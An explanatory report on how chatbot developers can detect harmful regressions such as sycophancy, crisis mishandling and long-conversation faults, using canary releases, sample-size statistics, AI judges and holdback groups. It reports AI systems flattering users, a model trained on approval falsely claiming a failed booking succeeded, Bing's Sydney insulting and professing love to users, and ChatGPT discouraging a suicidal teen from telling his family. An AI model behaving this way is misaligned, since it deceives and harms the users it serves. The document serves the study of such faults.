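This suggests using approval as a guardrail metric for pausing releases instead of using it to choose the winning version. A fall in approval is good evidence that something is wrong, but a rise is only weak evidence that all is well and shouldn't outweigh a warning from another source. The drawback is that a version that corrects earlier flattery might well lose approval, and a rule that blocked every release with lower approval would block that fix too. Someone would still have to read the conversations to find out why approval fell.

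### Alternatives to instant approval

**Delayed ratings.** OpenAI blamed its mistake partly on short-term feedback, but asking people for ratings later may not fix this. The pleasure of flattery mostly lasted in the closest test, a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Users of the flattering version kept rating its conversations as more helpful and feeling better after them, and their sense that it understood them grew.

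Meanwhile, they became less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral version were (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had labeled this measure exploratory in advance. Still, it appeared when participants were asked about the rest of their lives, while their ratings of the chatbot stayed favorable. Participants rated each session as it ended, so the trial doesn't show how they would judge advice after acting on it. A company could learn that by showing people an old conversation and asking them to rate it again.

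**Later regret.** A company could also ask users whether they wish they had ignored the chatbot's advice. The low ratings for regretted messages suggest that this would work for decisions with quick and visible results. It would work poorly for false beliefs, because most of the users whom Sharma and colleagues found acting on such beliefs continued to express them and voiced no regret. The researchers could also detect regret only when a user voiced it in the same conversation, so they must have missed some. They used it to study past conversations, not to choose between two versions of a chatbot.

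A company can measure task success by checking results, without relying on users' opinions. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. Training on user approval taught the model to claim that the booking had gone through, because users rated that answer highly. Counting actual bookings would have revealed the lie immediately.

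Results are harder to collect when they happen outside the conversation. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week trial of chatbots that coached people to exercise, with step counts recorded alongside ratings. Eighteen participants did not complete it, and people who drop out may be the ones the coaching didn't help. Exercise can at least be measured, but for the woman who put her savings into a food truck, the outcome may take years and will depend on much besides the chatbot's advice. Task success is therefore a suitable measure for bookings, code and arithmetic, but it is hardest to measure for the personal advice where flattery does the most damage.

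Companies already track whether people return, and a bad product should lose customers over months. Kohavi and colleagues rely on this idea for Bing. They also warn that running an experiment longer doesn't make the estimate more precise for several of Bing's key metrics, so a longer test of retention may not give a clearer answer.

People may keep using a chatbot for reasons other than the quality of its advice. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to a companion chatbot and others played word games. After the study, 14 people continued with the chatbot and 40 with the games, even though the games gave no advice. The result also suggests that chatbots don't hook everyone who tries them. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 people who already used chatbots socially and found that those who used them more intensively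 at the start were also more engaged later. It also links sustained companionship to lower well-being. The study is observational, so lonely people may just use companions more, but a company that looked only at retention would count even its unhappiest long-term users as successes.

**A guardrail metric for sycophancy.** The most direct fix is to measure sycophancy itself and decide beforehand that an increase is bad, however much people like the new version. Developers can have an AI judge label conversations, or they can ask users. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a questionnaire for users that measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In a test with about 290 people, those who talked to a highly sycophantic chatbot gave it scores 2.3 standard deviations higher than others gave a less sycophantic one, which is a very large gap for a questionnaire. Excitement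 scores differed by only about half a standard deviation.

The test chatbots were built to differ, and a real update may change the tone far less. Users also may not always recognize when a chatbot is flattering them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Asking users about specific behavior, such as whether the chatbot ever disagreed, may work better than asking whether it was honest.

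Companies can also measure sycophancy in real traffic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, in a passage that Willison quotes, reports sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two subjects where it was unusually common. A release team could use figures like these to set a baseline for each subject and a limit that a new version must not exceed. Anthropic's figures and the questionnaire results show that a team could build such a guardrail, but neither comes from a test of whether to release an update, so they don't show how well it would work during a rollout.

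## How many conversations a canary needs to reveal a change in behavior

A company that has a measure of flattery and a limit for new versions still has to grade enough conversations to tell a real change from chance. If 12 of 100 conversations with the old version are flattering and 16 of 100 with the new one, the new version may be worse, or its users may happen to have invited more praise. The number of conversations needed depends mainly on how common the behavior is and how much it changes. A few hundred can be enough to detect a change in a common fault, but a rare one may take millions.

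### The sample-size formula

When a measure sorts each conversation into yes or no, a standard formula gives the number required:

n = (z_significance + z_power)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

- n is the number of conversations, or users, in each of the two groups.
- p₀ is the rate of the behavior in the old version, and p₁ is the rate in the new version that the team wants to be able to detect.
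- z_significance depends on how many false alarms the team accepts. It is 1.96 if a harmless change may trigger one in 5% of tests, counting both apparent rises and apparent falls (a two-sided test).
- z_power depends on the statistical power, the probability of detecting a real change of the given size. It is 0.84 for 80% power, at which the team misses one such change in five.

With these settings the first factor is about 7.85. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed.

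Suppose flattery rises from 10% to 15% of conversations. The term in brackets is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2175 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each group needs about 680 graded conversations. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take about 14,700 per group.

A starting rate near 10% is realistic for some kinds of conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of chats in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Those chats made up only about 6% of the sample, so a team would have to search roughly 11,000 conversations per group to find 680 of them. Relationship advice made up 12% of the guidance chats, and 25% of those relationship chats showed sycophancy. To detect a rise from 25% to 30%, a team would need about 1,250 relationship chats per group, which would mean searching about 170,000 conversations per group.

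The 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power are conventions, and a release team might reasonably choose differently, because a missed fault harms users while a false alarm only delays the release. If the team tests only for a rise and accepts a false alarm in 10% of harmless releases, it can reach 95% power with about 9% more data.

### Rare signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people.

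OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, and had outside experts review its definitions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety team then analyzed a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI says its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It doesn't give the sample size or the system's error rates, and it warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A release team should therefore compare a canary with a control that the same system has graded over the same period, rather than with an old published figure.

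In a second illustration, the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania rises by half, from 0.07% to 0.105%. Each group now needs about 112,000 users, more than 160 times as many as in the first illustration, where flattery also rose by half. In groups of that size, the team would expect about 78 people with such signs in the control and 118 in the canary, so its decision would depend on a difference of 40 people. If the team graded single messages instead, the starting rate would be 0.01% and each group would need about 785,000 messages.

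OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users in crisis, not the share who get bad replies. A worse model might increase the figure by feeding people's delusions, but bad replies to people in crisis would be a more direct sign of a regression, and they are even rarer. If 10% of people in crisis received a bad reply and a new version raised that to 15%, the rate among all users would rise from 0.007% to 0.0105%. Detecting that increase would take about 1.1 million users in each group.

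### When the judge makes mistakes

A company can't easily have people read everything that 112,000 users wrote in a week, so it would use an AI judge. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, relate the true rate, p, to the rate that a judge reports:

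observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The third illustration uses a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Of a million people using the old version, 700 show signs of crisis, and the judge flags 560 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300, or 9,993 people, so about 95% of its flags are false. With the new version, it flags 840 of the 1,050 real cases and 9,990 other people. The total rises from 10,553 flags to 10,830, an increase of less than 3%, although the true rate has risen by half. Each group needs about 2.2 million users to detect that increase.

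| Change in the true rate | Needed per group, no judging errors | Needed per group, with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, 10% to 11% of conversations | 14,700 | 21,200 |
| Flattery, 10% to 15% of conversations | 680 | 970 |
| Signs of crisis, 0.07% to 0.105% of users | 112,000 | 2.2 million |
| Signs of crisis, 0.07% to 0.14% of users | 34,000 | 550,000 |

The same judge is adequate for detecting flattery but very inefficient for crises. For rare behaviors, specificity matters most. Raising it from 99% to 99.99% would cut the required 2.2 million conversations to about 160,000, while perfect sensitivity would cut them only to 1.4 million. A company would therefore gain more from having a person or a stronger model recheck the flagged conversations than from using a judge that misses fewer cases.

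OpenAI's system may do much better than this invented judge. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of users, its raw figure could not be as low as OpenAI's 0.07%, so OpenAI either has far fewer false alarms or has corrected for them. But 99% specificity per user is hard to reach. If a judge reads one message at a time, wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and makes independent errors, it will flag about 18% of harmless users who each send 20 messages.

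A team that knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction removes the bias from the estimate but not the random noise, so it doesn't reduce the number of users required. A team that only wants to know which version is worse doesn't need the correction if the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, because the false alarms then nearly cancel out.

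But the judge's error rates may differ between versions. If the new version's style lowered specificity from 99% to 98.9%, the observed rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points even if the number of people in crisis stayed the same. A team that corrected both versions' rates assuming 99% specificity would wrongly conclude that signs of crisis had nearly tripled.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind when comparing two language models on biology questions. Using the same estimates of the judge's error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Checking the judge against human labels separately for each model fixes this, but a chatbot would then need new human labeling with each release.

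### What large and small services can measure

One percent of a service with 800 million weekly users is 8 million people, more than any row of the table requires. Even if each had only one conversation a week, the canary would produce nearly 800 conversations a minute, enough to detect the five-point rise in flattery. But one minute's conversations would all come from the same time of day, and Google advises running a canary long enough to get a representative sample. A random sample of the same size from the whole week would be more representative and cost no more to grade.

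With 8 million users in each group, the company could use the imperfect judge to detect a rise of about a quarter in signs of crisis, from 0.07% to 0.088%. A much larger control group would have almost no random error in its rate, so the canary would need only about half the number in the table. For a company this large, the cost of grading is the harder constraint. At 20 messages per user, also an invented figure, two groups of 2.2 million people would produce 88 million messages.

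If a developer has 10,000 weekly users, a 1% canary contains 100 people. At one conversation each per week, it would take about seven weeks to collect 680 conversations. Giving the new version to half of the users would provide 5,000 conversations per group within a week, but it would also expose those 5,000 people to any fault.

A test with 10,000 users is too small to detect the rise in signs of crisis, however the developer splits them between the canary and the control. With 5,000 in each group, the developer would expect three or four people showing such signs in the control and about five in the canary. The test would need 224,000 users in total even if the judge made no errors. Running it longer would mostly add conversations with the same people.

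To find rare faults, a small developer has to depend on offline evaluations with prompts chosen to provoke failures. OpenAI uses them too, because the faults are too rare to measure reliably in live traffic. Its mental-health set contains more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Automated graders scored an updated GPT-5 at 92% compliance with the desired behavior on this set, against 27% for the previous version. A few dozen conversations would reveal a difference that large. But OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

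### Early looks, many measures and repeat users

The formula assumes that the team looks at the results once, tests one behavior and counts each person once. Release teams often depart from all three assumptions.

The more often a team checks the figures, the more likely it is to get a false alarm, and a team that suspects harm will want to check every hour. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes developers at Netflix checking repeatedly with tests designed to be used once. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons in which the two versions did not differ, checking after every new pair of observations until each group had 5,000. Two common statistical tests, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons. Their sequential test, which allows for repeated checks,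 raised none.

The sequential test puts a band of uncertainty around each group's results, wide enough to stay valid no matter how often the team checks them. The team stops the release when the bands no longer overlap. It can also end the test when the bands are narrow enough to show that any difference is too small to matter. In real canaries at Netflix, the method detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds and a bug that stopped videos from playing after about 11 seconds. The older method would have taken half an hour or more.

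Netflix records these measurements automatically, but a chatbot company has to grade a conversation before it can count it. Checking results continuously also takes more data than checking them once. By Lindon and colleagues' formulas, at 10,000 observations and a 5% error rate, the sequential band is about twice as wide as one for a single look, so it needs roughly four times the data for the same precision. It is therefore best suited to large faults that end the test early. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reduces the time a streaming canary needs by adjusting for other known differences between observations. A chatbot team could try adjusting for the subject of each conversation.

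The Netflix test also compares the whole range of results, because a few very long delays can drive people away even if the average delay is unchanged. If a judge scored flattery on a scale, the same comparison could reveal extreme flattery of a few users that might not show in the average.

Tracking many behaviors also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless release has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. If a single failed check blocks a release, as in Google's canary service, most harmless releases would fail. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen metrics, but even 12 metrics at the same 5% rate would give a false alarm 46% of the time. The team could divide the 5% among the 20 measures, allowing each 0.25%, but this nearly doubles the sample, from 680 to about 1,300 conversations per group in the flattery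 example.

Repeat users reduce the information in a sample. Ten conversations with one person who always asks for praise reveal less than ten with different people. The usual adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, is how similar conversations from the same user are. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, and the required sample rises from 680 conversations to about 2,500. A team can avoid the problem by keeping only one conversation per person. When Anthropic filtered its sample of a million conversations for unique users, about 639,000 remained.

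### When nothing turns up

If a team grades n independent conversations and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If faults occur in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An experienced tester who has 50 conversations with a new model and notices nothing wrong can therefore rule out only faults that occur in more than about 6% of such conversations.

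If 1,000 users show no sign of a fault, it could still affect up to 0.3% of users, which is 2.4 million people on a service with 800 million weekly users. To rule out a rate of 0.07%, the team would need about 4,300 users with no cases. These upper bounds are 3/n, where n is the number of users, and they rise to 3.75/n if the judge misses one case in five.

A comparison can show no significant difference even when the new version is worse. If each group has 680 conversations and flattery appears in 10% of both, the new version's true rate could still be about three percentage points higher than the old version's.

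### Too few users or no measure

OpenAI failed to detect the flattery in its GPT-4o update of April 2025 because it had no measure of sycophancy, not because it had too few users to test on. Even 1% of ChatGPT's users would have been thousands of times more than it needed to detect a five-point rise in sycophancy.

OpenAI had a live measure of sycophancy by August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users, based on a random sample of responses. If the old rate was 10%, about 200 responses per group would be enough to detect a 69% fall. The result shows a company can measure sycophancy during a live test, though this measure may favor GPT-5. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, and if its live measure resembled that score,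 the model may have learned to do well on the measure without improving as much in other ways.

OpenAI also had no measure of users' mental distress at first. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Once the company began measuring distress, sample size became the obstacle.

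OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports live measurements of bad replies in sensitive conversations. These had "wide error bars" because such replies were rare and the A/B tests were relatively small. Both offline and live results suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant handled emotional reliance worse than the October version of GPT-5, though the live result had low statistical confidence. On mental health, the offline score fell from 0.944 to 0.883, while the live measurement showed a slight improvement, also with low confidence.

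The live test gave a warning about emotional reliance, but the result was inconclusive. OpenAI launched the model and kept measuring, since the full release would supply more data. With hundreds of millions of users, it could have run a larger or longer test, so the biggest companies use small samples partly because they choose speed over certainty. A small developer has too few users to make that choice when a fault is rare.

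Adding users doesn't help detect a fault that nobody has defined. If a chatbot's financial advice becomes slightly more reckless, a company may have millions of relevant conversations but no rate to enter for p₀, because it has never decided which replies count as reckless.

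## Faults that take long conversations, weeks or several releases to appear

Some faults appear only after many exchanges in one conversation. Others affect people gradually over weeks of use, or grow in small steps over several updates, each of which looks harmless compared with the one before. A canary that lasts hours or days can miss all of these, even with millions of users and a good measure of the behavior, because adding users produces more conversations per hour but doesn't make the faults develop sooner.

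### Bing Chat in early 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes a phased release. People joined a waiting list, and the company limited access so that it could learn how they used and misused the chatbot before it let more people in. The preview limited exposure as a canary release does, but the chatbot was a new product, so there was no earlier version to serve as a control.

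A week into testing its Bing chatbot, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that 71% of testers had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up, though Bloomberg (2023) put the figure at 77%. But in the same post, the company warned that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or give replies out of line with its "designed tone". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes a worse case, in which the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was really Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

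Microsoft's explanations were that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the person talking to it. Within days, the company announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that it was capping conversations at five turns and each user at 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It soon raised the conversation cap to six turns, and by June to 30, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

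Microsoft says it learned about the trouble with long sessions during the preview, although its experts had tried to provoke the chatbot beforehand. This is what optimists expect of a limited release. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", which was probably an overstatement. By April 2023, Microsoft was using a program to simulate users in conversations with Bing, which GPT-4 then labeled for harmful content. Such a program can easily ask 15 questions in a row, so an offline evaluation could have found the fault if someone had decided to run long conversations and grade their tone. The preview included long conversations without anyone planning them, because some testers chose to chat for two hours.

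Testers also recognized the fault without a control, because a search engine that declares its love for a user is clearly misbehaving. A subtler change late in a conversation, such as a growing reluctance to disagree, would have been much harder to spot without a control.

### Complaints months before the launch

Microsoft had already tested the chatbot with the public. A spokesperson said the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models under the code name Sydney. On 23 November 2022, a user there named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed".

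*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a user who asked Microsoft on a forum to remove the bot or fix it completely. The support agent didn't seem to know what the complaints were about and asked whether this was a Bing issue. After the February launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

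There is good evidence that people complained. Mollman read Gupta's post on Microsoft's site, and Willison (2023) links to an archived copy, since Microsoft's forum is no longer online. Mollman could not confirm that the quoted replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them. But Gupta posted almost three months before the launch and so could not have copied the replies that later became famous. Parakhin's admission also makes it unlikely that the replies were invented.

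It is less clear who at Microsoft knew. Bloomberg reports that the company had spent months tuning its models to fix such disturbing responses, which is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's first statement. Microsoft told Bloomberg only that lessons from the earlier tests helped inform the new version.

Accounts also differ on how closely the chatbot tested in India resembled the one Microsoft launched. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that a safety board run jointly by the two companies learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users. According to Windows Central, the Wall Street Journal also reported that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. The Indian outlet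 Madhyamam, citing the New Yorker, writes that Microsoft first denied and later confirmed that GPT-4 was in the test. If GPT-4 was in the test, the Indian users were testing something close to the final product, and Microsoft missed a better warning than its reference to "earlier models" suggests.

The optimists can cite the February preview, but the Indian test is evidence against relying on exposure to users alone. Users in that test encountered the fault and described it accurately to Microsoft in writing, and the company launched anyway. A limited release needs someone who reads the complaints, knows which version they concern and can pass them to the people deciding whether to launch.

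### Why a short canary misses late faults

A canary that lasts one hour can't contain a complete two-hour conversation. Even in a longer canary, short conversations far outnumber long ones. Microsoft reported that only about 1% of Bing chats had 50 or more messages.

Suppose 1% of conversations are long enough for a fault to develop, and the fault appears in 10% of those under the old version and 20% under the new one. Across all conversations, the rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. By the formula in the previous section, a team that grades a random sample needs about 23,500 conversations per group to detect the rise. If it grades only the long conversations, it needs about 200 per group. It still has to collect about 20,000 conversations per group to find them, but it grades over 99% fewer.

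Sorting conversations by length can also mislead. If the new version offends people, they may leave early, and the long conversations will come from users it didn't offend. A flattering version may draw more people into long chats. In either case, the team would be comparing different sorts of users. It can check for this by also counting faults among everyone it assigned to each version, however long their chats were.

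If release software assigns each request to a version separately, as it might for a web page, a conversation may begin on the old version and continue on the new one. The model reads the earlier exchanges before it replies, so the old version's tone can carry over and hide the change. To avoid this, the company has to assign whole users to a version and grade only conversations that started on it. The canary then has to last as long as those conversations do, including the ones people put aside and resume later. Anthropic's chatbot Claude once had a fault in resumed conversations.

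OpenAI has acknowledged that its guardrails can "degrade" in long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did so after the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. A reviewer who saw only one of the replies with a hotline number would have marked it as correct. To find the fault, someone would have had to read the replies together.

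A canary might also miss this fault because the control may have it too. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that compared the two, said GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems but found that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had since made its safeguards more reliable in long chats.

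### Effects on people over weeks

A chatbot may change how people live in ways that no single transcript would show. For example, someone who talks to it each evening might gradually stop calling friends, even if every conversation looks acceptable.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that looked for such effects. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive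 use that harms the rest of a person's life.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, had less contact with others, depended on the chatbot more and showed more problematic use. These links held after the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier scores, and the strongest was with emotional dependence. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and hardly changed over the four weeks, so a team that watched only usage would have missed these links.

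The chatbot's form had a less clear effect. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 for text. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, but the advantage faded with heavy use. The voice itself led people to talk longer, so holding time equal removes part of the effect a company would want to know about. A release team should instead compare everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to the other.

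The trial has other limits, most of which Fang and colleagues point out:

- It had no group without a chatbot. On average participants became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, but holidays or the season could explain both changes.
- The researchers didn't assign the amount of use beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may harm people, or people whose lives are getting worse may turn to a chatbot more.
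- Four weeks may be too short for slower effects, and participants could use only the form of chatbot they were given.
- Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI, though the findings were hardly flattering to the company.

The trial appeared in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. The company therefore already had evidence from its own researchers that its heaviest users fared worst, which was a reason to look further before treating the update's higher return rate as good news.

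A company could run such a trial before a release without an enormous sample. Loneliness scores in the trial had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4. To detect an average difference of 0.1 points between two versions with 80% power, the company would need about 930 people per group, and fewer if it adjusted for their starting scores. Time is a greater obstacle than sample size. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks. If it had held each update back for a four-week trial and a few weeks of analysis, the next update would have been nearly ready by the time OpenAI could decide whether to release the previous one.

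### Holdback groups

Companies can measure slow effects without delaying a release by using a holdback group. They give the new version to almost everyone but keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old one for months after the canary release ends. They then compare the two groups on measures such as complaints, signs of distress or answers to a questionnaire.

For a service as large as ChatGPT, the held-back group could be a tiny share of users. With an error-free judge, detecting a 50% rise in signs of psychosis or mania would take 112,000 users, or about one in 7,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. A small service would have to hold back a large share of its users to detect even common effects.

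The main expense for a large company is keeping the old version running. It has to reserve computers for a model that hardly anyone uses, fix its security problems and make new features work with it. Users kept on the old version also go without improvements. If the new version handles suicidal users better, withholding it from some users for half a year becomes hard to defend, and the company may have to end the comparison early. People who dislike the old version may also leave or open a second account, which makes the comparison less reliable because those who remain are no longer a random sample.

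Above all, a holdback group doesn't protect the majority of users. If the company discovers after three months that the new version makes people lonelier, nearly all its users will have had that version the whole time. To limit the harm, it would have to give the new version only to a small group until the effects are known. That would turn a canary release of a few days into a soak period of several months, during which competitors would probably release several models.

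### Drift from one release to the next

A canary release compares a new version with the version just before it. Once the new version passes, it becomes the control for the next one, and any fault it introduced becomes part of the baseline.

Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 10% of conversations, and each of five updates raises that rate by a tenth:

| Version | Conversations with flattery | Rise over predecessor | Rise over original |
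|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 11.0% | 10% | 10% |
| Update 2 | 12.1% | 10% | 21% |
| Update 3 | 13.3% | 10% | 33% |
| Update 4 | 14.6% | 10% | 46% |
| Update 5 | 16.1% | 10% | 61% |

If the team grades 1,000 conversations per group, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, it has only an 11% to 15% chance of detecting any one of these steps. The chance that all five pass is about 50%. If the team compared the fifth update directly with the original, it would detect the difference 98% of the time with the same number of conversations. Grading more conversations would make the single steps easier to detect, but this would help only if the team treated a rise of one percentage point as a reason to stop. A manager who sees 11% instead of 10%, along with better mathematics scores, might well approve such a release five times in a row.

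OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how, over several releases, its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find the level especially alarming at the time.

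The words became even more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and OpenAI looked for the cause. The "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did.

The system prompt for Nerdy asked for playful language, but that explained only part of the habit. OpenAI compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favor the responses with those words. Training therefore made them more likely when the model wrote as Nerdy. They also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion, because what a model learns in one setting can carry over to others. OpenAI adds that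 developers may then use the model's responses in further training, which strengthens the habit again.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. As a stopgap, the company added a standing instruction not to mention goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

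The goblin case is only partly an example of small changes going unnoticed. A 175% rise in the word's use is large in relative terms, and a canary that counted the word would have caught it at once. Nobody was counting it before users complained, and once OpenAI had the figure, the word was still rare enough to seem unimportant. The company had set no threshold for treating it as a problem, so each release could use the word more often.

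Counting words takes little compute and needs no AI judge. A team could compare the frequency of every word in the canary and the control, and so detect a habit that nobody had foreseen. But a new model's phrasing differs in many ways, so someone would have to pick out the differences that matter from a long list of harmless ones. Flattery and bad judgment are even harder to detect this way, because they don't depend on any particular word.

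### Fixed references and absolute limits

To catch drift, a company can compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor. If it allowed at most 25% more flattery than the original, it would stop the third update in the table. It could also set an absolute limit, such as flattery in 12% of conversations, which would stop the second update.

An absolute limit doesn't depend on having a good reference version. If a company's fixed reference were a version that already flattered users, such as the one OpenAI went back to in April 2025, the company would preserve that fault.

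But an absolute limit is hard to apply when users change what they ask about. Relationship advice, where Claude was unusually sycophantic, made up 12% of the guidance chats that Anthropic studied. If that share grew to 20%, the overall rate of sycophancy would rise from 9% to about 10.5% even if the model hadn't changed. A release team with a limit of 10% would then block a harmless update. If users moved toward safer subjects, the overall rate could stay below the limit even if the model had become worse.

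Running the reference version on live traffic alongside the new one solves this, because both receive the same mix of questions. But this has the drawbacks of a holdback group, and the comparison becomes less fair every year, because the old model may lack the new one's tools and memory and people used to newer models may write to it differently. Sending both models a fixed set of prompts costs less, but the prompts become less representative of real use as people find new uses for chatbots.

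The team can also calculate a separate rate for each subject and combine the rates in fixed proportions, so that a shift toward relationship advice no longer affects the total. It then has to decide how to handle subjects that appear after it sets the proportions. A week into the Bing preview, Microsoft noted that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it had not fully envisioned. Proportions fixed before the launch would have left those conversations out of the total.

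## Faults in serving code and prompts that passed testing at OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike slow drift, a fault in serving code starts on a clear date, when someone deploys it, and engineers can usually end it by restoring the old code. Canary releases are meant to catch such faults, so they are the fairest test of the optimists' claim. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several in detail.

### ChatGPT's nonsensical answers in February 2024

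On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving people answers full of nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). A language model handles text as numbered tokens, which are words or parts of words. It writes a reply by calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking one at random according to those probabilities. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the picking step. On certain configurations of graphics processors (GPUs), the serving code produced wrong numbers and therefore wrong words.

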